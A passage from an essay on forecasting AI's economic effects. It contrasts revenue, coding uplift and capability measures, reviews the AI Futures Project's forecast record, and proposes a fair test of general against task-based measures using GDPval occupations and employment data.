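Revenue also measures what customers pay, which can differ greatly from what they gain. In the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Anthropic's Claude Code rose about twentyfold per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while output, measured in pull requests, rose about 1.7-fold. A measure that forecasts AI revenue well could therefore still be a poor guide to productivity.

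To forecast when AI will take over coding, the AI Futures Project gives less weight to revenue than to "coding uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up programmers. Uplift is closer to the event the group wants to predict but harder to measure. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 4 times in April 2026, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR believed was too low. Forecasts based on uplift, revenue and METR's time horizon gave similar dates. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the assumptions for all three, and agreement doesn't show that any of the forecasts is accurate.

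The group estimates that AI has progressed at about 70% to 90% of the pace described in *AI 2027*, its scenario from April 2025. Its biggest error was expecting AI to become much more prominent among the public's concerns. The survey it had chosen to measure this showed no increase, though the group suspects that the survey is at fault. Either way, a fairly good forecast of capability did not give the group a good forecast of its chosen social measure.

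### A fair contest between the measures

None of these studies compares how well a general measure and a task-based one forecast the same outcome, so the claim that capability terms track change better has some support but no direct test. The exposure ratings helped to identify the occupations where hiring of young people would weaken. A single score for AI could not have done this because it is the same for every occupation. But the ratings are fixed, so they could not have shown when hiring would weaken, which an index that rises over time might be able to forecast.

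Researchers could compare the two kinds of measure fairly by using both to predict the same changes. OpenAI's GDPval contains tasks from 44 occupations, and payroll records show how many people work in most of them. One forecast of next year's employment in each occupation could combine the exposure ratings with the general index. A second could replace the index with the models' success on that occupation's tasks, and a third could add reliability and price. Each would also have to beat a forecast that only continued the occupation's recent trend.

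The researchers would need to publish the forecasts before the year began and repeat the exercise, since 44 occupations in one year might not be enough to show which forecasts are better. If using success on an occupation's own tasks clearly reduced the forecast errors, that would be good evidence for capability terms. If it made little difference, the general index would be the sensible choice because it is much cheaper to maintain.

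The most accurate measure might come too late to act on. Counting the tasks employers have already handed over to AI would probably predict next year's employment better than any test of a model. But a government that needs two years to set up retraining could be better off with an earlier, less accurate forecast.
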